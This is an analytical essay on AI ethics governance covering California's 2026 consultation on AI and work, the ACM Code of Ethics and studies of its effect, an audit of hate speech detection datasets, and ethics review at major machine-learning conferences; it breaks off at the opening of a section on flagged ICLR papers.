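The largest recent exercise by an American state was open to every resident of California. From 7 May to 2 July 2026, Engaged California, a state programme, collected opinions on how AI was affecting work, according to its *Impact of AI on work* (2026). In a second phase, a smaller group held live discussions. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) promised that this group would reflect the state's workforce, and the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* said its members would be chosen by lottery from those who had expressed interest.

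A lottery among volunteers is weaker than a lottery among everybody because, even if organisers balance the group by occupation or age, all its members will be people who cared enough about AI to sign up. Lafont makes the same complaint about open consultations, which tend to attract wealthier and better educated participants.

The state published the results on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news report based on the governor's announcement, gives no number of participants but lists the three themes with the most support. Californians wanted the state to hold AI companies accountable for harm, to protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and to set rules for where and how people can use AI safely. None of these is specifically about jobs, which the state had asked about. This shows an advantage of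 letting people write their own answers, since a survey with fixed proposals about employment might have missed all three. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted to make companies "open up their black box", which is close to what Buhmann and Fieseler mean by prioritizing traceability.

California also came closer than the companies to promising to act. An executive order of 21 May directed state departments and agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", so an agency needs some reason to ignore them but can decide for itself what is practicable. By the October announcement, the commitment was that the recommendations would help guide policy. California already had several laws on AI, including its 2025 law on severe risks, so even a new law on one of the three themes would not prove that the consultation caused it.

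A modest remedy is to make the government report what it did with each recommendation. AB 2103, a bill described in an analysis by the California Legislature, proposed this for Engaged California. The Office of Data and Innovation would include the follow-up to the previous year's deliberations in its annual report to a legislative committee. Agencies could still reject citizens' recommendations, but legislators would be able to see when they did and ask why. The bill would also let outside organisations help pay for the programme, but not help choose the topics or take part in the deliberation.

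## How the framework differs from codes such as the ACM Code of Ethics

Computing societies had codes of conduct, which set out what members should and should not do, long before Buhmann and Fieseler proposed their framework. The best known is the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. ACM adopted a code in 1972, updated it in 1992 and adopted the current version on 22 June 2018. This version already includes duties to avoid harm and do good, so an AI researcher who belongs to ACM might wonder what the three-part framework adds.

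### What the ACM Code contains

ACM (2018) published the Code in a booklet with fictional case studies. The Code has four parts containing 25 principles, each with a few paragraphs of guidance. The first part covers general ethics, including honesty, fairness and privacy. The second covers professional work, the third is for people in leadership positions, and the fourth covers compliance.

The ACM Code's first principle is to contribute to society and to human well-being. When the interests of different groups conflict, professionals should give priority to the needs of the less advantaged. This is more definite than anything in Buhmann and Fieseler's grid. The guidance on this principle also covers minimising the negative consequences of computing, so doing good and preventing harm overlap in the Code as they do in the grid.

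The second principle is to avoid harm, which the Code defines as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". People who cause harm by accident should undo or reduce it as far as they can. People who deliberately build harm into a system must make sure it is justified. In one case study, for example, security experts write a program to destroy criminals' servers. Professionals should also report any sign of danger. If their leaders do nothing, professionals may have to "blow the whistle", but they should check the facts carefully first.

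Principle 2.5 of the ACM Code calls for thorough evaluation of computer systems and their effects, with "extraordinary care" for machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, or not deploy it at all. Buhmann and Fieseler also want people to keep observing systems that even the developers don't understand, but the Code states more directly that the alternative is not to deploy them.

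Principle 3.7 concerns systems that become part of society's infrastructure, for instance in health care or government. The leaders of organisations that develop such systems should set policies for fair access and keep monitoring how much society depends on the systems. Where suitable standards of care don't exist, computing professionals have a duty to make sure someone develops them.

These principles can conflict. The preamble describes the Code as a basis for making decisions, "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems." Professionals have to weigh the relevant principles themselves, treating the public good as the most important consideration.

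Many AI researchers also belong to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which adopted a code nearly identical to ACM's in January 2019. AAAI mostly replaced "computing professionals" with "AI professionals", but it also changed the guidance on privacy. ACM's version says professionals may use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, while AAAI's says they must use it in accordance with the applicable laws and regulations. A researcher who collects strangers' photographs to train a face-recognition model in a country with weak privacy law might therefore follow AAAI's guidance while violating ACM's.

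### Complaints, sanctions and revisions

Unlike most ethical guidelines for AI, the Code has a complaints procedure. Under the version in force in 2022, ACM accepted complaints about its members and members of its special interest groups, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of its Committee on Professional Ethics decided whether to pursue a complaint and, after an inquiry, whether the member had broken the Code. A member who disagreed could have a hearing before the ACM Council, the society's governing body, or sometimes before three Council members. The full Council could impose a penalty only if three-quarters of its members voted for it. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM.

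ACM has since changed this procedure, and appeals now go to a separate ACM Appeals Committee instead of ACM's president. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* dates an update of the enforcement policy to March 2024. The Code itself appears to be unchanged since 2018, but a revision may be coming. The report, which runs to June 2024, mentions a presidential task force on the Code, and projects on the Code's role in AI ethics and its application to non-members.

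Few people use the complaints procedure. An article in ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, reported in early 2023 that ACM received five to ten complaints under the Code each year, of which two to five were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM received about 100 complaints a year about publication offences such as plagiarism, and could act on about 35. It keeps its proceedings as confidential as it can, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any Code complaint concerned a harmful product. The number of Code complaints may be low because members rarely break the Code, but perhaps also because people worried about a product don't think of complaining to ACM.

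The health-care software shows how little such a complaint might achieve. The manufacturer is a company and can't be a member, so someone would have had to identify individual developers who belonged to ACM. The 180 days might well have passed by the time Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, although the chair could accept a late complaint. ACM could also have declined the case once New York's regulators took it up, because its policy lets it leave a matter to an organisation with a greater interest.

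Even expulsion from ACM would not stop a developer from working, because programmers, unlike doctors, generally need no licence. Academic researchers have more to lose, since a ban from ACM's journals and conferences could damage their careers. ACM can also reach researchers who are not members, because it requires all its authors and reviewers to accept its publication policies and can refer serious violations to the ethics committee.

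### The Code and the framework compared

| | ACM Code | Three-part framework |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | ACM members, though ACM intends it to guide all computing professionals | Nobody formally; it is a proposal, mainly for firms that develop AI |
| What it requires | 25 principles, from avoiding harm to crediting other people's work | Preventing harm, doing good and helping to govern AI |
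| Who decides in a hard case | The individual professional, or ACM if someone complains | Experts, mini-publics and the wider public deliberate, but nobody clearly has the final say |
| When the duty applies | From research to the disposal of a system | From design to monitoring after release |
| What happens on a breach | Anything from a letter of admonishment to expulsion | No formal penalty, though critics can publicise the failure |
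| How the text can change | The ethics committee recommends changes and the ACM Council approves them | No procedure; scholars can publish another version |

The framework and the Code overlap most on preventing harm and doing good. Under the Code, professionals should disclose a system's limitations, avoid discrimination, understand where their data came from and protect people's autonomy, all of which have close counterparts in the grid. Both also cover a system's life before and after its release. Developers who had followed the Code conscientiously would probably have found the bias in the health-care software, because they would have evaluated its effects on patients as well as its accuracy.

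The Code partly covers the responsibility to govern, since it requires computing professionals to make sure that missing standards of care are developed. But this duty appears in guidance on systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, and professionals could fulfil it by writing the standards among themselves. The framework's responsibility to govern begins at the design stage and involves people outside the profession.

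The Code also allows more secrecy. Professionals should respect trade secrets and protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the Code. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". A developer who found the bias in the health-care software could have told a regulator but probably not a newspaper. Buhmann and Fieseler, by contrast, rely partly on the press to publicise such failures.

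### Who decides in a hard case

One of the booklet's case studies shows how differently the two treat outsiders. Quinn, a fictional medical researcher, has built a tool that links genetic test results, clinical diagnoses and social media posts so that the team can study how genes affect social behaviour in people with psychological disorders. An ethics board approved the study because all the data were anonymous or public and the people had opted in to their collection. Quinn then finds a bug that sometimes merges several people's records into one. The team considers the bug minor, but Quinn suspects there are others and suggests publishing the tool's code so that other researchers can check it.

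Publishing the code would make the research easier to check, but it could also help someone identify the patients. According to the booklet, Quinn's team should consult the ethics board again and consider sharing the code only on request and under restricted terms. The team must also fix the bug and tell the people in the data about the risks.

This advice is sensible and takes the patients' interests seriously. However, the researchers and the board make all the decisions, and the patients only receive information. In a deliberation of the kind Buhmann and Fieseler propose, patients could also object to linking their diagnoses with their social media posts at all. They might care much more about that than about how the team shares its code.

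The Code gives outsiders some role. Professionals should seek "peer and stakeholder review" whenever appropriate, and the preamble recommends open discussion of ethical issues. But the professional decides when a review is appropriate and how to respond to it, whereas Moore's conditions let outsiders contest the result.

An advantage of the Code is that researchers can use it immediately. Quinn could apply it in an afternoon, while a mini-public on the project would take months and money to organise. A small research group could hardly do this for every project, so individual researchers will probably still have to decide most hard cases, and they need some guidance in the meantime.

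ACM could also bring its code closer to the framework. According to an earlier article in Communications of the ACM, one aim of the last revision was to express the computing profession's consensus on ethical issues. The ethics committee appointed an international task force, whose members were to include experts in law, philosophy and public policy, and planned several rounds of drafts and comments. For the next revision, ACM could also ask a randomly selected group of citizens to comment on the draft, and add a broader duty to govern to the code. The framework would then have the support of an organisation that can sanction its members, although ACM would still have no power over companies.

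### An experiment with the Code

ACM intends the Code as a basis for ethical decisions, but for a long time nobody seems to have tested whether it changes them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States, most of them over 40.

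The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The control group (90 people) read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The Code group (78 people) read that it was built on the ACM Code. They saw a short version of the Code and could open the full text in another tab.

The participants then read eleven vignettes, or short descriptions of ethical dilemmas. McNamara and colleagues based most of these on questions programmers had posted in an online forum, about topics such as collecting users' data, reporting wrongdoing and being honest with customers. They adapted the others from a 1998 study of business students. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. For each vignette,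 participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Some students might have skipped the Code, so the researchers also tried excluding two who had neither opened the full text nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company. The result was the same.

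In the Volkswagen vignette, about 43% of the professionals who had seen the Code were willing to build software that evaded a test, compared with 38% of those who had not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the Code made people more reluctant.

### What the null result can show

Some accounts of the experiment overstate its findings. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff summarised the main finding as that codes have almost no effectiveness and do not change professionals' behaviour. NC State's own announcement is titled *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), although it quotes Emerson Murphy-Hill as saying only that the researchers were "unable to find any effect".

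The experiment did not find that the Code had an effect, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. With about fifty professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 27 percentage points on a vignette. It would usually have missed a difference of 10 points, though a code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having. On the vignette about reporting wrongdoing, 71% of the professionals who saw the Code chose the first action, compared with 59% of the control group. This gap is probably due to chance, since the researchers made 22 such comparisons, but the experiment could not have distinguished it from a real effect of the same size.

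The experiment may also understate the Code's effect, because people in the control group had just read that their employer valued strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared the Code with a general reminder to be ethical, and both may have some effect. In addition, 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code, so some people in the control group may have been familiar with its contents.

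Some vignettes left little room for the Code to improve students' choices. One resembled the case of an engineer at Waymo, the self-driving car company, who took its code home before leaving for a competitor. In that vignette, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office instead of downloading work to a personal drive.

McNamara and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Giving an ethical answer in a questionnaire carries no risk, whereas acting ethically at work may put a promotion or a job at risk. The best argument for taking the null result seriously is that if reading the Code doesn't change even the easy answers, it seems unlikely to change difficult decisions simply by informing people.

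Earlier research cited by McNamara and colleagues suggests that a code can also give employees a reason to refuse an unethical order. Volkswagen's engineers did object to the emissions software, but to their managers and not to the authorities. Perhaps they already knew it was wrong and needed support more than information. Participants in the experiment had no manager pressuring them, no colleagues to appeal to and no penalty for breaking the Code. The experiment is good evidence that reading a code for a few minutes does not have a large effect on stated choices, but it provides little evidence about a code that an employer or a profession has enforced for ten years.

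### The news-story finding

The researchers also asked whether participants recognised any real events in the vignettes. Nineteen students, but only one professional, mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those students was willing to build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44, a statistically significant difference. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone helped them see the connection between their work and notorious cases.

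The idea is promising, but the evidence is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, so those who recognised the story may already have been more interested in ethics. They may also have known which answer would look bad. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a review with the same title as the paper, notes that the sample was small. A proper test would give half the participants a news story about one scandal, then ask everyone about a different kind of dilemma to see whether the lesson applies more generally.

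### Other studies of codes

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment, either with developers or with AI researchers. Earlier research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies, mostly of business, that found fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. On computing, they cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, which found that codes did little to prevent employees from misusing computers, for example by writing viruses. People's tendency to deny responsibility for their actions had a larger effect.

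Enforcement may explain part of the difference. In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined the results of three decades of research on unethical decisions at work. They found that people made fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced their codes, but that having a code had no detectable effect by itself. Most of these studies could not prove cause and effect, since an organisation that enforces its code probably does other things to encourage good conduct. Still, the finding suggests that a code that leads to only a handful of investigations each year may do little to change conduct, and that a framework with no means of enforcement may do even less.

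Other researchers blame the content of codes. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites earlier findings that codes often lack guidance people can act on. Jan Gogoll and colleagues argue in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) that the values in codes are too general to determine what a developer should do. A developer can then pick the principle that supports a decision already made, or fall back on gut feeling. In Quinn's case, for example, someone could cite the principle on professional review to justify publishing the code, or the one on privacy to justify withholding it. ACM's drafters might reply that they expected people to read the principles together and use their judgment, but this relies heavily on the judgment of people working under deadlines.

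Pay and career prospects may matter more than the wording of any code. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, studied how 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States chose jobs. Most gave more weight to pay, location and workplace culture than to ethical and social issues, despite having been taught some ethics. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, 59 of the 63 students said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. The two groups answered different questions, but someone can easily value ethics at work and still choose a better-paid job.

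Like Buhmann and Fieseler, Gogoll and colleagues think discussion can settle what general principles leave open, but they propose that development teams discuss ethical questions themselves, as part of their ordinary work. A team could begin at its next weekly meeting, without waiting for anyone to set up a mini-public. If the developers of the health-care software had discussed whether cost was a fair measure of need, one of them might have spotted the problem. But they would all have been used to predicting costs, and the discussion would not have included any patients the software had passed over.

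## What the framework shows when applied to hate speech research

Researchers can also use Buhmann and Fieseler's three-part framework to assess completed work. In 2024, Wong applied it to 48 hate speech detection systems published between 2016 and 2020. These systems learn from posts that people have labelled by hand, then predict whether a new post is hateful. Wong's review appears to be the only study that has used the framework to judge a body of AI research.

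Hate speech detection is a suitable case for applying the framework because researchers regularly justify it by its benefit to society. Wong doubted that many people outside universities were using the results. The field's most cited paper, by Thomas Davidson and colleagues (2017), had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar but only two in Overton, a database of policy documents from 188 countries.

Wong gives no such figures for other fields, though, and policy documents generally cite far fewer papers than academic papers do. A social media company could also train its moderation software on Davidson's data without publishing anything that cites the paper. The two citations suggest that officials rarely use the paper, but others outside universities may still use it.

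### How Wong rated the systems

The three responsibilities are too broad to score a dataset on, so Wong used a more detailed list. Behera, Bala and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible natural language processing*, had proposed eight principles for software that handles human language. They interviewed 15 people in senior positions in various industries, whom they found by snowball sampling, in which each informant suggests others. According to Wong, they were building on Buhmann and Fieseler's 2021 article. The principles are:

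- human-centred values, which include respecting people's autonomy and involving the communities a system is meant to help
- transparency about how researchers designed the system and where it may be biased
- well-being, or benefiting people, society and the environment without harming them
- privacy and security
- reliability, meaning that the system works consistently for its intended purpose
- fairness, which includes making the system accessible to vulnerable groups
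- interrogation, or giving people an effective way to challenge the system
- accountability, which requires human oversight while the system is being developed and used

Wong examined only the training data of the 48 systems in an earlier survey of the field, using evidence from publications and public data repositories. For each principle, Wong scored a system 0 for no evidence (reported as not met), 1 for some evidence (partially met) or 2 for good evidence (met). Davidson's dataset, for example, scored 2 for reliability and interrogation but 0 for privacy and accountability.

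Wong then grouped the principles under the three responsibilities, placing human-centred values and transparency under preventing harm, well-being and privacy under doing good, and the other four under governance.

Four of the principles keep the same name and number almost throughout the paper, so their results are the clearest:

| Principle | What counted as evidence | Met | Partially met | Not met |
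|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Documentation of the system | 81.3% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Interrogation | A listing on Papers with Code, or use in a shared task | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Privacy and security | Removing identifying details, or restricting access to the data | 39.6% | 43.8% | 16.7% |
| Accountability | Ethics approval, or designing the system with the people affected | 0% | 4.2% | 95.8% |

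The systems scored best on qualities that academic publishing already requires. Wong attributes the high score for reliability to peer review, since reviewers expect authors to document their work. Interrogation was assessed in a similar way, through Papers with Code, a website that matched papers with their code and data, and shared tasks, in which several teams compete on the same problem. These help other researchers find faults, but they don't help someone whose post a system has wrongly labelled as hateful.

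Of the 48 systems, 46 scored 0 on accountability. The other two come from one paper, for which Yi-Ling Chung and colleagues (2019) worked with staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that respond to online hate. Together they produced CONAN, a collection of hateful messages with suggested replies. Wong counts the two systems as detection systems, although they were designed mainly for answering hate speech.

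Wong also raises an easily overlooked harm to the people who label training data. They have to read large numbers of hateful posts, and research on content moderators suggests that such work can cause secondary trauma. A team building a system to protect others could therefore harm its own annotators, even if it recruited them from the community it wanted to help.

### Problems with the ratings

The names of the other four principles change within the paper. Principle 1 is human-centred values in the opening list but well-being in the results. Principle 2 changes from transparency to human-centred values, and principle 3 from well-being to fairness. Principle 6 is fairness in both places, but transparency and, once, reliability in the discussion. So readers can't be sure, for example, what percentage of systems met the fairness principle.

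This has limited effect on the overall result, because no more than 6.3% of the systems fully met any of these four principles, whatever they are called. Also, 46 of the 48 systems have the same score on principles 3 and 6, so Wong may largely have measured the same thing twice.

A smaller discrepancy is that Wong gives the number of publications as 37 in one place and 38 in another, but the list of systems contains 37. Several teams produced two or three datasets, which Wong counted as separate systems although they often had identical scores, so percentages of systems give these teams extra weight.

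Wong describes the ratings as subjective and reports no check by a second rater. Some of the ratings are puzzling. For human-centred values, Wong says that systems earned partial credit by recruiting annotators from relevant backgrounds, while those that relied on anonymous crowdsourcing failed. Yet Davidson's dataset, which used a crowdsourcing platform, scored 1, while an Indonesian dataset by Ika Alfina and colleagues, which Wong lists as having 30 manually recruited annotators, scored 0. Wong may have had good reasons that the paper does not give. Wong offers the supporting evidence on request and encourages others to conduct similar reviews.

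The ratings also depend on what researchers chose to write down. A team might have obtained ethics approval or consulted a community group without mentioning it in a short conference paper. The 95.8% is the share of systems whose documents showed no evidence of accountability. The share that actually lacked it could be lower, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

The grouping under the three responsibilities is debatable as well. Wong puts privacy and security under doing good, whereas Buhmann and Fieseler put security under preventing harm. If privacy moved there too, well-being would be the only principle left under doing good, and just two systems fully met it. Governance has the opposite problem. A well-documented dataset is useful, but documenting it does little to build the institutions that Buhmann and Fieseler had in mind, so the high score for reliability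 makes governance look healthier than it was. (How much of that duty an individual researcher can carry is a separate question.)

### What an audit of this kind can establish

A review like Wong's can find duties that a whole field has neglected. When 46 out of 48 systems show no sign of ethics approval or participatory design, the omission looks like a habit of the field, whereas a single paper that doesn't mention the people targeted by hate speech might just have lacked space. Research teams, funders and journals could do something about that habit.

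Researchers could have noticed this without the framework. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field from the perspective of ethics and human rights, had already urged researchers to ask which groups a system would affect and whether they had engaged with those groups. It based this advice on general principles of professional responsibility, including those in the ACM Code. Wong's main addition was to count how often researchers had done such things.

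The review cannot show whether the framework changes research. Buhmann and Fieseler published the framework in 2021, after all 48 systems had appeared, so nobody who built them could have followed it. Testing its effect would require comparing teams that used the framework with similar teams that did not, preferably with random assignment and raters who did not know which teams had used it. Rating newer datasets would be less informative, because much else about AI research has changed since 2020.

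The review also does not explain why policymakers and NGOs make so little use of the research. Wong suggests that poor ethical decision making may be responsible, but concedes that the review cannot determine the cause. Evidence for his suggestion would have to show that systems with better ratings had more users.

Other applications of the three responsibilities are further from AI. *Analyzing SDG interlinkages* applies Voegtlin and Scherer's original version to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, using bans and levies on plastic as examples of governance. It repeats a warning that firms may pick "friendly goals" that they comply with anyway. Research teams could treat Behera's eight principles the same way, advertising their reliability, which peer review already encourages, and saying little about accountability.

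### A reliable dataset in the wrong country

A year after the review, Wong (2025), in *Stronger Together*, tried to use Davidson's data to find out whether a detection system could monitor hatred on social media in New Zealand. People there had become more concerned about it after a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019.

Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for words and phrases associated with hate speech, and paid crowdworkers to label about 25,000 of the posts. The crowdworkers labelled 5.8% of these as hate speech and 77.4% as offensive but not hate speech. Wong trained a language model on these labels and applied it to posts from New Zealand and the United States between June 2018 and May 2023. The model classified some posts as offensive but none as hate speech in either country.

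Wong then adapted the model to local English with 50,000 posts from New Zealand. Its scores on Davidson's own categories improved, and it now labelled between 486 and 588 New Zealand posts a year as hate speech. But the words typical of these posts included "bugger", "digger" and "staggering", apparently because they resemble slurs in the training data. In the first model's figures, offensive language also appeared to be declining, although the Disinformation Project, a New Zealand research group, had reported that hate speech against LGBTQ+ people was increasing.

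The test was limited because Wong had no hand-labelled New Zealand posts to measure the errors against, and the sample included only users who shared their location. Wong also acknowledges misapplying the data, which Davidson and colleagues had not designed for New Zealand. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how well their system did its original job. But it shows that a top score for reliability is of little help to a charity or government that wants to use a dataset somewhere else.

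Davidson and two colleagues had found another problem in 2019, when they tested systems trained on five Twitter datasets, including their own. All the systems showed substantial racial bias against African-American English. Such a system may label the people it is supposed to protect as abusive. The researchers discovered the bias by running the systems on new posts. An audit of documents would have missed it unless the original authors had reported it.

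### Whether later research serves the people targeted

Since 2020, some researchers have moved from detecting hate speech to counterspeech, or replying to it. NGOs already do such work, so this could have brought researchers closer to the people affected. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 computing studies of counterspeech to see how far such groups took part. It classes six as consulting stakeholders and four more as consulting or possibly including them. In 26 of the 74 studies, the researchers or other academics labelled or evaluated the replies.

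CONAN has the best record on accountability of the datasets in Wong's review. Nearly half of the 74 studies reused existing data, and about two-thirds of those used CONAN or one of its successors. NGO staff had helped to create these datasets, but many later researchers reworked them without consulting anyone outside computer science. Dinkar and colleagues describe a "growing disconnect" between the research and the communities most affected.

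They also held focus groups with five NGOs that deal with online violence against women. Before replying to a post, the participants wanted to know when it was written, how many people had seen it and how well the writer seemed to know the target. Answering an old post may only draw attention to it. Some participants would use sarcasm against a person with a large following, but a kinder tone with a young person at risk of being radicalised. Others had strict rules against engaging with perpetrators.

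Researchers could not easily follow this advice because the existing datasets did not record such details. About 43% of the studies did not mention which group the hate speech targeted. This is better evidence for the value of participation than a low accountability score, because it identifies what the researchers had missed. But the evidence is limited to five organisations working on one kind of abuse, and Dinkar and colleagues did not test whether replies based on the advice work better. They also point out that participation needs funding and contacts. One team had used crowdworkers because it had no direct access to experts at NGOs.

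Research on detection also fits poorly with the rules that governments and platforms apply. *HatePRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared dataset papers with the regulations of 14 countries and the policies of 14 social media platforms. Only 16% of the papers aligned with countries' regulations, and 8% with the rules of the platforms that supplied their data. A moderator would find it awkward to use a system built on a different definition of hate speech from the one they apply.

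Some of this mismatch may not be the researchers' fault, since Rizwan and colleagues found that only 43% of the countries regulated online hate speech. Matching official rules is also different from serving the people targeted. If a country's law leaves out disabled people, for instance, a dataset that includes abuse against them would match the law less closely but be more useful to them.

A few projects have put their systems into use. In Finland, Salla-Maaria Laaksonen and colleagues (2020) helped develop a system to monitor hate speech during municipal elections. According to Wong, they found that turning hate speech into data had distracted them from working with their partners. Another team, led by Chung, built a tool in 2021 that helped NGO staff find anti-Muslim posts on Twitter and suggested replies. Rizwan and colleagues report that the suggestions received high praise. The tool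 evidently met a need among the staff, but their praise does not show that Muslims on Twitter received less abuse.

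## Whether ethics review at conferences changes research

Most of the hate speech datasets in Wong's review came out before the large machine-learning conferences began asking authors about ethics. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations). Papers there count heavily towards jobs and promotions, so the organisers have power over researchers that the drafters of most ethical codes lack. Since 2020 they have used this power to ask for impact statements, checklists and ethics reviews.

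### From impact statements to ethics reviews

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers expect computer scientists to discuss the bad effects of their work as well as the good ones. NeurIPS adopted the idea for its 2020 conference and required every paper to include an impact statement on the work's possible effects on society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that it did not apply to them. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics experts to examine.

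Authors got little guidance on impact statements, and some of it conflicted. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS promised on one web page not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but warned on another that it might reject papers for ethical reasons.

The NeurIPS organisers dropped the compulsory statement in 2021, after a survey in which authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors instead had to complete a checklist, which included a question on whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. NeurIPS also published ethics guidelines and said it could reject a paper on ethical grounds, although the organisers described the ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive".

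### What authors wrote in their statements

Nanayakkara and colleagues read impact statements from the 2020 conference's 1,899 papers in random order, grouping passages by theme. They stopped after 300, when new statements were adding little. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% mentioned the environment and 6% mentioned jobs. Authors often treated efficiency as good in itself, without explaining whom a faster method would help.

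In 24% of the statements, authors indicated who should deal with a problem, such as practitioners, other researchers or policymakers. Most statements described the effects of finished work, so Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors had probably written them near the end of their projects. By then it was too late for the exercise to influence much of the research, partly because the organisers had announced the requirement when many projects were well advanced.

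In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers still on the conference website. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones individually. In 185 papers (10%), the authors had in effect opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers.

The average statement had 169 words, about seven sentences. The longest, at 4,337 words, belonged to the paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. But Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement.

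Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms for "positive", which appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms for "negative", which appeared 3.6 times. They acknowledge that this measure is crude. A sentence saying that a method could help hospitals, for example, describes a benefit without using any of the words they counted.

When the statement became optional, far fewer authors wrote one. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, 2022) searched the papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 (33%). A year earlier, 90% of papers had included some attempt at one. The search could have missed discussions that used other words, but the researchers read a dozen of the papers without a match and found none.

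The researchers then analysed a random sample of 231 statements, using categories they had developed by reading 340 statements as a group. They looked for signs that authors thought they could do something about a harm and accepted responsibility for doing it. In 14% of the statements, authors attributed possible harm to malicious users, and in 18% to people who might apply the method in the wrong setting. Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five (2%) described one that the authors had carried out. One of the five was an algorithm that reduced the computing power needed to train a model, which its authors might well have wanted for other reasons.

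Liu and colleagues worry that writing impact statements could be counterproductive, because authors who keep explaining that the consequences are outside their control may come to believe it. Neither they nor anyone else has tested this. The statements show what authors were willing to write, but a researcher could redesign an experiment for ethical reasons without mentioning it there.

### What the ethics reviewers asked for

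The 2021 ethics reviews are more informative because authors had to respond to a particular objection. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers. About 70% raised questions that required ethical judgment, such as whether a method would worsen discrimination or surveillance. Another 22% dealt with policy matters, such as missing documentation of ethics board approval.

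Two-thirds of the ethics reviews recommended adding material, and only six recommended removing anything. About half asked the authors to identify or discuss a problem, while 27% recommended steps to reduce it, though some of those steps were only further discussion. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" the concerns but should be able to explain how these affected the value of their model.

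Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and every reply accepted at least some of the suggestions. One team promised to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs that its creators had withdrawn. The team said it had used the collection only because an earlier paper had. Replacing it would change the research itself, and an outsider could spot the problem more easily than a team following its field's habits.

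But these were mostly promises about papers that NeurIPS later accepted. The reviews of another 215 papers, which it rejected, stayed private. The organisers rarely made acceptance conditional on the recommended changes, and they checked that authors had made the changes only when it was.

### The rules in 2026

The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) still requires the checklist but not a separate section on impact. Authors may discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counts towards the page limit, which leaves less room for the results. Reviewers can ask for an ethics review under eight headings, including privacy, safety, discrimination and environmental impact, but only for a concern that would justify rejection if it proved correct. They should report clear violations, such as a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, directly to the area chair, who oversees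 the paper's review.

Ethics reviewers advise but cannot reject a paper themselves. NeurIPS (2026) said in its call for volunteers that rejections for gross violations of its code are rare, and that in past cases it had invited the authors to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors can choose whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper. These policies protect authors from the stigma of a mistaken flag, but they will also make a study like Liu's harder to repeat.

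The other two conferences rely more on statements. ICLR recommends an ethics statement, but the only statement it requires is about the use of AI. It also expects contributors to acknowledge its code of ethics, which it describes as guiding principles and not as prescriptive. In its 2025 rules, ICML told authors to use their impact statement to address any use of copyrighted material in their datasets.

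### What happened to flagged papers

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) was the first study to follow flagged papers after they left a conference. It used ICLR because ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

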